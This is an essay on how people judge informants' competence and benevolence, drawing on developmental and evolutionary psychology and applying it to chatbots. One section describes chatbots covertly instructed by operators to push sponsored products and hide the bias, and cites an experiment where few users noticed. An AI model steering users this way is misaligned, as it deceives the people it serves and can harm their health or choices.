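# Judging competence and judging benevolence when a source shows no visible motive

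## Two questions to ask of any informant

People learn most of what they know from others, including teachers and newspapers. These informants can be wrong or can mislead, so a listener has to judge both their competence and their benevolence. An informant is competent if she has true information on the matter at hand, and benevolent if she intends to share it truthfully with this audience. People often judge a human informant's benevolence by asking what stake she has, meaning what she gains or loses by what the audience comes to believe or do. This method works poorly when she has no stake, or has one that nobody can see. Such cases are old, but software that answers questions in fluent prose has made them much more common.

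The usual limit for an adult is four grams of paracetamol (acetaminophen) a day, and eight can injure the liver. Suppose four sources tell a man that eight grams a day is safe. A salesman says so because the manufacturer pays him to. A kind friend says so because she misremembers the leaflet. A chatbot gives the same figure, although nobody at the company behind it wanted the figure to be wrong. A second chatbot also gives it, and the company behind that one secretly takes money from the manufacturer to encourage heavier use of the drug.

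The man faces the same danger each time, but he knows to be wary only of the salesman, because he sees no motive to distrust in the friend or the two chatbots. The plain chatbot, the one without a secret sponsor, is a realistic example. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, cites an audit in which physicians judged 5–13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions to be unsafe.

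### Competence and benevolence

Epistemic vigilance refers to the mental processes people use to guard against being misinformed, whether by accident or on purpose. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have a set of mechanisms for this, which work alongside trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another enough to walk close together, but they also keep a low-level, mostly unconscious watch on everyone's path, and they watch more closely when somebody looks absent-minded or aggressive. Vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, and a vigilant listener may still believe nearly everything she hears.

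On their account, a reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent. She is competent if she has genuine information, rather than misinformation or none at all, and benevolent if she intends to share that information with her audience. The kind friend is benevolent but not competent about paracetamol. The salesman may be competent, and if he knows that the ceiling is four grams, he fails only in benevolence.

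The two questions date back at least to Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, which traces false statements and bad advice to three causes. Some speakers lack good sense and form a false opinion. Others form a true opinion but are too dishonest to voice it. A third group is sensible and honest but lacks goodwill toward its hearers, and so may fail to recommend the course it knows to be best. Good sense corresponds to competence, while benevolence in the modern sense covers both honesty and goodwill. Aristotle says no other cases are possible, but he leaves out speakers who talk about a matter without having any opinion on it.

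Sperber and colleagues write that a speaker fails the benevolence condition when she makes assertions she does not regard as true, "through either indifference or malevolence". Benevolence in this sense is therefore different from warmth and requires more than the absence of ill will. A man at a bus stop who invents directions rather than admit that he is new in town wishes the stranger no harm and gains almost nothing. He still fails the condition, because he had no intention of sharing anything true. A listener who asks only what the man stands to gain tests for self-interest but not for indifference.

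Listeners rely heavily on the question of whether a speaker stands to gain, and part of the reason may be evolutionary. Sperber and colleagues hold that deception, more than honest error, makes vigilance indispensable. Another reason is that the obvious alternative, watching the speaker for signs of lying, works badly. The research they review finds that people, including those with training, are poor at detecting lies from non-verbal behaviour, even when the liar is three years old. This makes knowledge of the speaker's interests valuable evidence.

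### Who to believe and what to believe

Both conditions concern the source of a message. Sperber and colleagues distinguish vigilance toward the source (who to believe) from vigilance toward the content (what to believe). A listener can judge some contents without considering the source. She can accept a logical proof from a known liar, and she can reject the spoken sentence "I am mute" whoever says it. Most claims fall between these extremes, and she has to check them against her existing beliefs. This need not take much effort, because understanding a sentence already brings some relevant beliefs to mind, and she may notice a contradiction in the process.

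When a report contradicts what a listener believes, she uses both kinds of vigilance, weighing her trust in the source against her confidence in the belief. If a drunk in the street tells her there is a white elephant around the corner, she rejects the report. If Gil, who looks barely twenty, says he is 29, she gives up her own guess, which she wasn't sure of, because he is an authority on his age. The choice is harder when she trusts the source and is also sure of the belief it contradicts. She must then lower her confidence in one of them, and she can't tell which from the message alone.

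A pharmacist who reads "eight grams" will reject it without considering who wrote it. The man with the bad back doesn't know a figure that would contradict it. Kubsch shows the same problem in a physics lesson, where a student asks an AI system why a dropped ball bounces lower each time. One wrong answer, that each bounce uses up some energy, contradicts the school rule that energy is conserved. Another attributes the lower bounces to the work that gravity does on the ball as it rises, using the language of the work-energy theorem. It is just as wrong, because gravity restores on the way down the kinetic energy it removed on the way up, but a student who has not yet learned this will find no contradiction. Checking content therefore protects people best on subjects they already know, which are not usually the ones they ask about. Kubsch recommends that readers who cannot place a claim suspend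 judgment and take it to someone who can check it. That is sound advice, though it gives up some of the convenience of asking a chatbot.

When a listener can't judge a claim by its content, she judges its source. She may form a general impression ("Mary is a trustworthy person") or a more specific judgment that depends on the topic, the audience and the circumstances. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom one can generally trust on Japanese prints, "but less so when she is selling one herself". Joan knows just as much about prints when she is selling one, but her stake in the sale gives the listener less reason to believe her.

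Fitted trust is the better policy, but it takes mental effort, and people often rely instead on a general impression, which they form quickly. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov that Sperber and colleagues describe, participants judged photographs of faces after either a tenth of a second or as long as they liked. The quick and slow ratings correlated at 0.73 for trustworthiness but only 0.52 for competence. These correlations measure agreement between the ratings, not their accuracy. Still, general impressions need not be baseless. Someone who deals with the same people for years may find that steady honesty benefits her, and her reputation will then carry real information.

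It is especially tempting to judge a chatbot by a general impression, because one program answers questions on everything. A hundred good answers about cooking and spreadsheets give a user some evidence of competence, but little of it applies to drug doses. And if the operator has a deal with one manufacturer, all hundred answers may have been honest because none of them concerned that manufacturer's product.

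### What a language model is

The core of a modern chatbot is a large language model, a program that takes the text so far, including the user's question, and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

Developers build such a model in two main stages. During pre-training, they run a huge amount of text through it, much of it from the internet, and adjust its numerical settings, called weights, to improve its predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. This stage supplies most of the model's ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the other techniques in use as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes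 from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Models make things up partly because they are trained to predict a likely continuation, which is not always a true one.

Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant. In one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare the model's answers, and the training process adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. For mathematics and computer code, developers can instead reward answers that pass an automatic check. The newest systems still use human ratings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in its July 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers for "preference selection" as well as safety tests. A rater can prefer an answer for its accuracy, for its tone, or because it agrees with her, but the training process receives only the preference.

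The model is also only one part of what the user interacts with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The chatbot's operator may not be the model's developer. For instance, a shop may run its customer-service chatbot on a model built by another company. An operator can give the model standing instructions that the user never sees. The sponsored chatbot in the paracetamol example could work this way, even if it uses the same model as the plain chatbot.

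### Three sources that show no motive

A listener who looks for a motive and finds none may be dealing with a source that has no stake, has a hidden stake, or is indifferent to truth. These sources look alike to the listener, but they pass different checks.

The kind friend who is wrong about how much paracetamol is safe has nothing to gain by misleading the listener. The listener is right to judge her benevolent, but her goodwill is not evidence that she knows the safe dose. A mistake like hers, with no motive behind it, gets past the listener's check on competence, most easily when she is a nurse or just sounds sure of herself. The useful question to ask her is how she knows.

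The plain chatbot seems at first to belong with the friend. Kubsch argues that a language model's answer comes from no communicator whose interests a reader could weigh, and that no one stakes a reputation on the particular claim, so readers have to scrutinize the content instead. He adds that readers tend to imagine an expert behind the answer, based on the fluency and confidence of the prose. This argument is theoretical, and its central prediction about how readers behave is still untested. It seems right about the plain chatbot but goes too far as a description of chatbots in general, because a company runs each of them, and companies have interests.

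Those interests create a hidden stake, which defeats the benevolence check. The source may be fully able to give the right answer, so even good evidence of its competence will not expose the problem. There is a precedent in medical software that did not involve a chatbot. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's January 2020 press release, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, Practice Fusion asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert in the software that doctors used for patient records. The alert was meant to make doctors prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid maker's marketing department financed the payment and helped design the alert. A doctor who wondered whose interests the software served would have had little reason to suspect that a drug company's marketing department had paid for the alert.

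Chatbot companies now have the commercial means to make similar arrangements. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) notes that Google extended advertising to its AI-written search summaries on desktop in May 2025 and that OpenAI began a pilot of advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. A reader can allow for the stake behind a clearly labelled advertisement, but covert steering hides that stake. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book with the help of a chatbot. In one condition, the chatbot had instructions to push sponsored titles and hide that it was doing so, and only 14.6% of the participants in that condition reported noticing any bias. People have little reason to be suspicious when choosing a free e-book and might look harder at medical advice, but the Practice Fusion case gives little confidence that they would.

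A source that is indifferent to the truth passes both checks. Someone who looks for a motive finds none and wrongly judges the source benevolent. Evidence of knowledge doesn't help either. The man at the bus stop might have lived in the town for thirty years, but that doesn't make his directions any better if he says whatever comes to mind. Some critics say all language models are indifferent in this way, which would make the plain chatbot more like him than like the friend. Whether they are right depends on whether a model's output tracks truth in any meaningful sense, and philosophers disagree about that.

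The man with the bad back cannot tell from one wrong dose whether his informant is paid by a manufacturer or is a friend who misremembered a leaflet. A long run of answers might help him distinguish them. Payment should push the errors toward more of the manufacturer's product, whereas the friend could as easily have said two grams as eight.

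## Evidence that people judge knowledge and goodwill separately

A listener may judge competence and benevolence separately, or she may form one overall impression of a person as good or bad and use it for both. If she forms one impression, she should distrust two informants equally after watching them make the same mistakes, even if one was ignorant and the other was lying. She should also carry a good impression over to unrelated matters. If she makes two separate judgments, the cause of a mistake should matter to her, and each trait should count most on the tasks that call for it. Most of the relevant experiments use preschool children, whose judgments are still developing, so psychologists can see which abilities appear first.

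*The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) reports three studies with children aged three to five. In the first, even three-year-olds preferred the word of a benevolent informant to that of a malevolent one. In the second, the experimenters described an informant as a liar, and children did not show that they understood the informant's statement to be false until age four. In the third, the experimenters said instead that the informant intended to deceive the child. Children began to recognize the lie at around four and kept improving until about age six.

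Mascaro and Sperber distinguish three components of vigilance, which would mean that the benevolence check itself has several parts. A three-year-old can prefer a kind informant without knowing what deception is, perhaps because she likes him. But all three studies concern goodwill, so they don't show whether children judge knowledge separately.

In *Young children show more vigilance against individuals with poor knowledge* (Vanderbilt, Heyman and Liu, 2018), 167 three- and four-year-olds played a searching game with an informant who repeatedly gave wrong information, either out of ignorance or to deceive them. At first the children distrusted the ignorant informant more than the deceptive one. When the experimenters told them how their guesses had turned out, they came to distrust both about equally, but without this feedback the difference persisted. The children were therefore responding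 to the reason for the errors as well as to the errors themselves. Their greater distrust of the ignorant informant fits Mascaro and Sperber's finding that three-year-olds do not yet see that a liar's statement is false.

### Nice informants against competent ones

Researchers can also separate the two judgments by making them conflict, as Landrum, Mills and Johnston did in *When do children trust the expert* (2013). According to Jarrett's *Young children trust kindness over expertise* (2013), they introduced 48 children aged three to five to male twins, one an expert on eagles and the other on bicycles. The twins gave different names for obscure objects, and the children had to say which name was right. Four- and five-year-olds modestly favoured the twin with the relevant expertise, while three-year-olds struggled to do so.

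In a second experiment with different children, the twins also acted nice or nasty through their expressions, posture and tone of voice. The children accepted the nicer man's answer 70% of the time (chance was 50%), and they favoured the relevant expert only if he was also nice. The researchers then replaced one of the experts with a man they described to the children as having no relevant expertise. Children still chose the nice man's answers 62% of the time, and only 65% when he was the expert.

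In all three experiments, children seemed to find it harder to choose the relevant expert's answer than to credit him with knowledge. This points away from a single impression, which the results otherwise seem to reflect. Some children apparently knew who the expert was but sided with the other man anyway, perhaps because they weren't trying to get the right answer. A child who repeats a friendly man's word for a gadget might just want to get along with him. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions* draws a similar distinction between treating what someone says as evidence and having interpersonal reasons to trust him.

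Angie Johnston, a co-author of that work, later led a study in which 187 children aged three to five chose between a mean but accurate informant and a nice but inaccurate one. The accurate informant might call a spoon a spoon, while the other called it a giraffe. Johnston told the Yale Daily News that the team had expected the children to prefer the accurate informant, because even three-year-olds in earlier studies had rejected informants who misnamed familiar things. The children showed no preference. In the last experiment, the researchers told the children that one informant was smart and gave right answers, and that the other was not smart and did not give right answers. The children then followed the smart informant, even though she was mean.

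One explanation, a proposal described by Fusaro, Corriveau and Harris (2011), is that young children can usually infer a trait from behaviour or use a trait to predict behaviour, but tend to fail when a task requires both. A label such as "smart" removes the need to infer the trait. *Learning Who Knows What* likewise notes that preschoolers predict a person's behaviour better after hearing that he is nice than after hearing about a kind thing he did. Whether children follow niceness or expertise in these studies may therefore depend on how easily they can read each cue. Children could see and hear the twins' niceness in their faces and voices, but had to work out that an eagle expert would know about a particular object.

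*The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) combined 51 studies in three meta-analyses. When an informant's knowledge and social qualities conflicted, three-year-olds did not favour the more knowledgeable informant, but children aged four to six consistently did. Individual studies differ on the age at which this happens. *Epistemic or interpersonal* tested 134 children aged five to seven. The seven-year-olds chose informants to suit the task, but the five-year-olds were still less willing to learn from someone mean. These findings suggest that children get better at judging knowledge and goodwill separately as they grow older.

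### The halo effect and two kinds of thinking

The halo effect is the tendency to let a judgment of one trait colour the judgment of another. Lane, Wellman and Gelman found a clear example in *Informants' Traits Weigh Heavily in Young Children's Trust in Testimony* (2013), a study of 81 children aged three to six and 26 adults. Participants chose between informants with opposite traits, such as an honest person and a dishonest one. Both children and adults preferred to ask and believe people who were nice, smart or honest. Other tasks also indicated whether the informant had been able to see the relevant information. Children under five said that people with good traits were knowledgeable even when those people had no access to the information.

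People also infer goodwill from competence. *Children's selective trust decisions* (Hermes, Behne and colleagues, 2017) reviews studies in which children expected a knowledgeable person to be nice and a strong person to be both nice and smart. The paper's own experiment shows when children generalize like this. Seventy-five four- and five-year-olds saw pairs of puppets and chose which one should name a new object and which should do a job that needed strength. When one puppet was strong and the other weak, the children tended to choose the strong one for both tasks. They also tended to choose a puppet that had named things correctly over one that had not, even for lifting. But when one puppet was strong and the other knowledgeable, the same children gave each puppet the job that suited it, provided they could say which was strong and which was smart.

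*The Development of Selective Trust* (Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy) explains this pattern with two kinds of thinking. A fast, automatic process gives a default answer from simple rules. One rule is to trust whoever is speaking. Another, for cases where informants may disagree, is to trust the better one, regardless of what that informant is better at. A slower process can overrule the default by working out who has the trait that the task requires. It tends to operate when the simple rules give no clear answer, as when one puppet is strong and the other is knowledgeable. It requires some understanding of the traits and enough working memory and self-control.

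On this account, a child can use one overall impression in some situations and separate judgments in others. That would explain why children so often chose a nice man over a nasty expert, since the choice between nice and nasty already has an obvious winner. It would also explain why labels helped, since they spared children part of the slow reasoning. The account has better support than an explanation based on age alone, because even the older children who matched puppets to jobs fell back on the simple rule when one puppet was plainly better. However, it is flexible enough to fit many results after the fact. It also predicts that adults who are hurried or distracted will fall back on the same rules, which would be a stricter test.

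### Character and competence in adults

Adults can tell generosity from skill, but they do not simply add the two together. Researchers examined this with an investment game in which a player can pass money to a partner, who is really a computer program. The partner tries to solve a numerical puzzle. Solving it multiplies the money by eight, and failing loses all of it. The partner also secretly decides in advance whether to return half of the proceeds or keep everything. Before investing, the player sees how the partner did on earlier puzzles and whether the partner shared in an earlier game.

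In the first experiment, 328 undergraduates each started with a hypothetical €10. They passed an average of €4.29 to a partner who had solved his puzzles and shared. They passed €1.98 to one who had solved them but kept everything, no more than the €2.06 they passed to one who had failed and kept everything. Skill raised trust only in a partner who had shared, which fits multiplying the two judgments better than adding them.

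The rules of the game explain part of this result. A partner who keeps everything is a bad investment however clever he is, so a player who only wants to make money should ignore his skill. But a generous partner who fails the puzzle is just as bad an investment, and the students still passed him €3.11. They rewarded his good character even though it could not make them any money in the game.

Later experiments used lottery tickets instead of money. In one, with 1,000 participants, the partner could again keep everything. In another, with 500, he had to return at least a quarter of the proceeds. The table gives the average number of tickets, out of ten, that players passed before they had any experience with the partner.

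| Partner's record | Partner can keep everything | Partner must return at least a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| More generous, solved the puzzle | 4.75 | 5.15 |
| More generous, failed | 3.62 | 3.79 |
| Less generous, solved the puzzle | 2.77 | 4.79 |
| Less generous, failed | 2.84 | 3.29 |

Once the rules guaranteed the players a share, skill raised trust in both kinds of partner by similar amounts. A guarantee can thus substitute for goodwill. Similarly, a patient choosing a surgeon may take the surgeon's good intentions for granted because of the profession and its rules, and think mainly about skill. The comparison with testimony has limits, because the players were deciding how much to invest, and a partner who keeps the money has not told them anything false.

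### When there is no sign of goodwill or ill will

The man in the paracetamol example has no record of kindness or malice from the plain chatbot. He might infer its goodwill from its apparent competence, as the halo effect suggests. Or he might presume goodwill from the start, as the patient does with her surgeon, and decide whether to trust the chatbot based only on its competence. He will trust a capable-looking source either way, so his trust doesn't show which he did. But if the chatbot began to make mistakes, he should start to doubt its intentions too if he had inferred its goodwill from its competence, whereas if he had presumed goodwill, he could still think it well-meaning but ignorant.

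There is good evidence that children start from a presumption of trust. *Optimistic expectations about communication explain children’s difficulties* (Mascaro, Morin and Sperber, 2017) suggests that a trusting stance supports verbal communication and often leaves preschoolers oblivious to deception. *Why should I trust you* (Stengelin, Grueneisen and Tomasello, 2018) tested children with a ball hidden in one of two boxes and a puppet that had seen where it was and volunteered a hint. In one version the puppet won a sticker if the child found the ball, and in the other only if the child failed. At the first hint, none of the 24 five-year-olds mistrusted the puppet that shared their interests, and only 6 of 23 mistrusted the one that stood to gain from their failure. Among seven-year-olds, 1 of 24 mistrusted the first puppet and 11 of 24 the second. The hint was always wrong, and after a single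 bad hint 21 of 24 seven-year-olds mistrusted even the puppet that had gained nothing by it.

The evidence that people infer goodwill from competence is thinner. Hermes and colleagues review studies in which children expected knowledgeable people to be nice, but they also cite work by Koenig and Jaswal in which children avoided an incompetent person on unrelated tasks without preferring an expert to a neutral person. This suggests that incompetence counts against a person more than expertise counts in their favour. Hoff (2016), in *Young Children’s Source Monitoring and Selective Learning from Problematic Individuals*, found a similar asymmetry in memory, with preschoolers remembering who was "not smart" or "not nice" better than who was smart or nice. The questions may also exaggerate how much children infer niceness from knowledge, because a standard forced choice does not let a child answer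 "neither" or "both", even when she has good reason to because she knows nothing about either person's kindness.

When the rules of the investment game guaranteed adult players a share, they rated the more and less generous partners' concern for them about equally before playing, at 4.18 and 4.02 on a seven-point scale. Yet players who rated the partner as more skilled also tended to rate him as more caring. The correlation was 0.49, compared with 0.25 in the experiment where the partner could keep everything. We would expect this difference if people use competence to judge goodwill when they have little useful evidence of character. However, this compares only two groups of players, and the researchers did not design the experiments to test that explanation. People who give high marks on every scale would also produce some correlation in both groups.

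Listeners may infer competence from very little. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, gave 225 children aged four to eleven a choice between a speaker who said only that "a dibleur is a dibleur" and one who said that it was a bird. Even the four-year-olds preferred to learn from the more informative speaker, although they had no way to check her claim. They switched to the uninformative speaker when the informative one's claims were clearly false. If adults share this preference, it would favor a chatbot that answers almost every question at length.

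The data thus support the idea that children trust sources by default and, to some extent, infer niceness from knowledge, but applying this to adults and chatbots is still conjecture. None of these experiments asked adults to rate the goodwill of a source whose intentions they knew nothing about. Default trust may also be weaker for machines, since *Living in a digital ecology* found that three- and four-year-olds judged robots and voice assistants by their past accuracy but generally trusted even humans who had been wrong.

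## Why vigilance looks for self-interest and passes over accidents

A wrong dose of paracetamol is as dangerous from a kind friend as from a paid salesman, yet people are warier of the salesman. One explanation is that vigilance evolved mainly to defend against people who gain by misleading others, rather than people who err by accident. This explanation rests partly on an argument about what keeps human communication worthwhile and partly on experiments about how people look for cheats.

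### The argument from deception

Sperber and colleagues begin with competence. Other people know things we don't, and they are mistaken no more often than we are, since everyone is one of the "other people" to someone else. A listener who believed every sincere statement would therefore benefit overall. She might benefit more by checking how much each speaker knows, but only if the checking were accurate enough and took little enough effort.

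The next premise is that a listener wants true and relevant information, while a speaker wants to produce some effect on the listener. The speaker therefore has reason to choose whichever message will produce that effect, true or false. Often the truth works best. Parents teaching their children gain nothing by misleading them, and neither do people coordinating a joint task. But people also talk to many others whose interests only partly overlap with theirs, and in those cases the speaker sometimes does best by deceiving.

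Deception can reduce the gains from listening, cancel them or turn them into a loss. Sperber had earlier argued that if listeners lost on average, natural selection would favour those who stopped listening, and speakers would then gain nothing by talking (quoted in Michaelian's 2013 critique of the argument, *The evolution of testimony*). Since people everywhere talk and listen, they must be adjusting their trust well enough to benefit from communicating. Sperber and colleagues conclude that vigilance evolved together with communication, mainly because of the risk of deception.

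The premise about competence is weaker than it looks because it ignores how much harm a mistake does. If a false report harms a listener as much as a true one helps her, she benefits from believing everything as long as more than half of what she hears is true. If a false report does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, more than 90% must be true. On matters such as drug doses, honest error alone could make vigilance worthwhile. The premise also relies on other people being like us, which is no guide to how often a chatbot is wrong.

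### Whether listeners or speakers keep communication honest

Michaelian objects that if vigilance kept communication reliable, people would be good at catching lies, and they aren't. Graham, in *Deception detection research*, describes a review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo that pooled 206 studies with 24,483 judges. In a typical study, half of the messages were lies, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Judges were right about 54% of the time. People also look for the wrong signs. In a survey covering 75 countries, nearly two-thirds of respondents said that liars avert their gaze. Of the 46 studies of gaze that Michaelian cites, only five found that liars looked away more than truth-tellers, and six found the opposite.

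Even the extra 4% may have little to do with the listeners' skill. Michaelian adopts a suggestion by Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, that a few people lie so badly that almost everyone catches them, while other liars go unnoticed. Similarly, students of any ability would average 55% on a true-or-false test with 90 impossible questions and 10 easy ones. On this view, listeners accept most of what they hear and become suspicious only when a speaker behaves oddly. Communication survives because speakers rarely lie, and they rarely lie because lying is risky and takes effort. A liar may feel guilty and lose her reputation, and she has to invent a consistent story, suppress the truth, and watch both her own behaviour and her listener's.

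Sperber and colleagues doubt that listeners trust by default, since a listener who wasn't already vigilant would not recognize when to become suspicious. Michaelian answers that listeners can notice odd behaviour with just the attention they need to understand a speaker. Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert seemed to support default trust. Participants read statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then saw whether each was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the second step tended to remember false statements as true. But learning that a Monishna is not a star had no consequences for them. Later experiments used statements whose falsity would matter more, such as "Patrick is a good father", and did not find automatic acceptance. This suggests that people check what they hear when it matters to them, though it doesn't show that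 they check well.

Sperber (2013), in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant*, replies that speakers are honest largely because listeners are vigilant. Reboul (2021), in *Truthfully Misleading*, explains how this could work. Vigilance filters out some false information and deters would-be cheats, who would lose their reputation if caught. Listeners can therefore be vigilant even if lying is rare. The deterrent is incomplete because a speaker can mislead while saying something true. If a listener asks whether Peter has finished his homework, she can answer that he has done some exercises, even if she knows he has done them all. If the listener later complains, she can say it was a misunderstanding.

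This dispute is partly about what counts as vigilance. Michaelian means catching a lie as the speaker tells it. He grants that people often discover lies later, from physical evidence or from someone else, but he classes this as ordinary sensitivity to evidence. If later discovery counts as vigilance, the fear of losing one's reputation, which he uses to explain honesty, depends on vigilant listeners. So do some of the mental burdens of lying, since a liar would not need a consistent story if nobody checked it. Liars would still feel guilt and have to work to suppress the truth. Sperber therefore has a good case that listeners help keep speakers honest, even though Michaelian is right that they rarely spot a lie from the speaker's manner.

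Listeners can detect lies much better when they know the speaker's motive. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) created an incentive that predicted when speakers would lie, and judges who knew about it told lies from truths almost perfectly. But in the paper's last experiment, people sometimes ignored a perfectly reliable clue of this kind and relied on illusory signs in the speaker's behaviour. In the 75-country survey, fewer than 1% of respondents mentioned a motive when asked how people can tell that someone is lying. The question may have steered them toward behaviour, but the figure is still surprisingly low if vigilance is mainly a search for self-interest.

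Neither side's account describes much protection against honest mistakes. Guilt, effort and fear of exposure restrain a liar, but not the friend who misremembers a leaflet, because she thinks she is telling the truth. They don't restrain a language model either. It needs no more computation to produce a false sentence than a true one of the same length.

### Looking for cheats with four cards

The evolutionary argument predicts that people pay special attention to bad intentions. The best-known experiments on this come from research on trade and favours led by the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. The experiments use a puzzle called the Wason selection task.

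*Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* describes the standard version. Four cards show A, T, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with an A on one side has a 4 on the other. Participants say which cards they must turn over to check whether the cards follow the rule. They must turn over the A, because the number behind it might not be a 4, and the 7, because there might be an A behind it. The T doesn't matter, since the rule concerns only cards with an A. The 4 doesn't matter either, because any letter behind it is consistent with the rule. Only about 10% of people choose just the A and the 7.

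People do far better when the rule is a social contract, which makes a benefit conditional on meeting a requirement. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, report that 65–80% of people choose the right cards when breaking such a rule would be cheating. People do equally well with unfamiliar rules, such as "if you get a tattoo on your face, then I'll give you cassava root".

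The cassava rule also shows how looking for cheats differs from applying logic. Taken literally, the rule is broken only if a man gets the tattoo and receives no root, but a cheat is a man who takes the root without getting the tattoo. When a rule puts the benefit last, as this one does, people tend to check those who took the benefit and those who did not meet the requirement, which is the right way to catch cheats but the wrong answer in logic.

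Cosmides and colleagues argue that natural selection produced a specialized mechanism for detecting cheats. Exchange between unrelated people cannot evolve if cheats can keep exploiting their partners, so people need to identify and avoid them. On their definition, a cheat takes the benefit and intentionally fails to meet the requirement. Intent matters because it helps predict what the person will do next. Someone who fails to repay a favour by accident will probably repay the next one, so a person who drops him loses a good partner.

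A simpler theory is that people become good at spotting broken agreements because they lose something when agreements are broken. The two theories make different predictions about accidents. If experience of losses were the whole explanation, people should spot accidental violations as readily as deliberate ones, because the loss is the same.

### How accidents change the search

Cosmides and colleagues tested their theory in four experiments. The first two examined whether it matters that the rule-breaker gains a benefit. In one, students read that members of a tribe had to tie a piece of red volcanic rock around their ankle before a certain activity. When the activity was going out at night, which students enjoy, 80% chose the right cards, compared with 52% when it was staying home and 44% when it was taking out the garbage.

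The other experiment used rules at a Sears department store. When a manager had to approve sales over $30, 72% of participants answered correctly. The share fell to 48% when a manager had to sign blue inventory forms, and to 32% when the rule only specified which bin the blue forms belonged in. Every rule in these experiments allowed an action only under some condition, but people did well mainly when breaking the rule would benefit someone.

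The third experiment concerned a rule that only students living in Dover City could go to Dover High School. Dover High was an excellent school, and the people of Dover City paid high taxes to support it. Participants imagined supervising four volunteers who processed the students' documents, and chose which documents to check. The right choices were the documents for the student assigned to Dover High and those for the student who lived outside Dover City.

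The rule stayed the same, but the volunteers differed. When the volunteers were mothers who had handled their own children's documents and might have cheated, 68% of participants chose correctly. That fell to 45% when the volunteers were angry with the supervisor and wanted to cause chaos, and to 27% when they were helpful elderly women who had become absent-minded.

The elderly women had neither a bad intention nor anything to gain, so this experiment could not separate the effect of intention from the effect of gain. The fourth experiment separated them, using about 350 people and eight versions of a similar story. The versions varied whether the volunteers meant to break the rule, whether they had children who could benefit, and whether cheating was easy. In the versions where cheating was difficult, code numbers prevented the volunteers from knowing which child each document belonged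 to. The table shows how many participants chose correctly in the four versions where the volunteers were mothers who could benefit.

| What the supervisor believed about the mothers | Cheating was easy | Cheating was difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Some intended to break the rule | 64% | 46% |
| Some might have made honest mistakes | 41% | 26% |

Across all eight versions, 46% of participants chose correctly when any two of the three factors (intention, benefit and ease) were present, and 26% when only one was. Removing that one too made no further difference.

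The drop from 64% to 41% is the most useful result for understanding errors made without a motive. An honest mistake would have benefited the mother and harmed the taxpayers as much as a deliberate violation, yet fewer people searched for it correctly. The simpler theory that people learn to notice whatever harms them does not explain this.

Cosmides and colleagues' results show that the mechanism searches less for accidental violations, although the researchers conclude that it does not search for them. Two in five people still chose correctly when the mothers might have made honest mistakes. Even on the version with absent-minded volunteers, people did better than on two comparison rules that involved no exchange. Some of the drop may come from the scoring, which counted only the exact pair of cards as correct. A participant who thought that an absent-minded volunteer might have mixed up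 anyone's papers could have checked all four students and been marked wrong.

### Rules about hazards

Accidents matter differently in rules about danger. Cosmides and colleagues give the example "if you are working with toxic gases, then you must wear a gas mask". The gas will harm a worker who forgot his mask as surely as one who refused to wear it. So if people have a way of reasoning about hazards that evolved to keep them safe, it should respond to accidental violations as well as deliberate ones.

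The psychologist Laurence Fiddick tested this prediction in *Domains of deontic reasoning* (2004), which examined whether "deontic" reasoning, or reasoning about what people may or must do, is all of one kind. According to Cosmides and colleagues, his participants detected accidental violations of hazard rules easily, and just as well as intentional ones.

Merely describing something as dangerous can improve the search. The rule about wearing a rock while taking out the garbage had produced 44% correct answers. In a parallel study, participants read that the tribe considered the garbage hazardous and that the rock gave protection, and 72% answered correctly. Cosmides and colleagues also point to studies showing that some brain damage impairs reasoning about exchange but not about precautions, which suggests that the two depend on at least partly different systems.

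An error with no motive behind it is more like a hazard than a cheat, because it can do harm without anyone intending it. People might therefore watch more carefully for a chatbot's mistakes if they thought of it as a possible hazard, like a medicine with side effects, than if they asked whether it was trying to exploit them. They could adopt the rule "if you take a dose a chatbot recommended, you must first check the leaflet". Fiddick's results suggest they would readily notice someone who had forgotten to check. But a skipped precaution is easier to notice than a false answer, and people need some reason to suspect danger before they adopt the precaution.

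### Whether cheater detection is a special ability

Sperber argues that vigilance evolved chiefly against deception, but he also disputes the idea that people have a special mechanism for detecting cheats. In 1995 he, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued that people choose cards by relevance, favouring those whose implications come to mind easily and seem important. On their account, a suitable story can make the answer obvious for many kinds of rule.

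Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) replied that the 1995 experiments had not included social exchanges or precautions. They tested cases where relevance and their theory predicted different choices, and the results favoured their theory. Cosmides and colleagues later added an argument from the school experiment. A violation should be most relevant when mothers intend to cheat despite the code numbers, because it would reveal that the safeguard had failed. Yet only 46% chose correctly in that version, compared with 64% when there were no code numbers. This argument relies on the researchers' own judgment of what participants would find relevant, so it is not decisive. Participants may have assumed that the code numbers worked.

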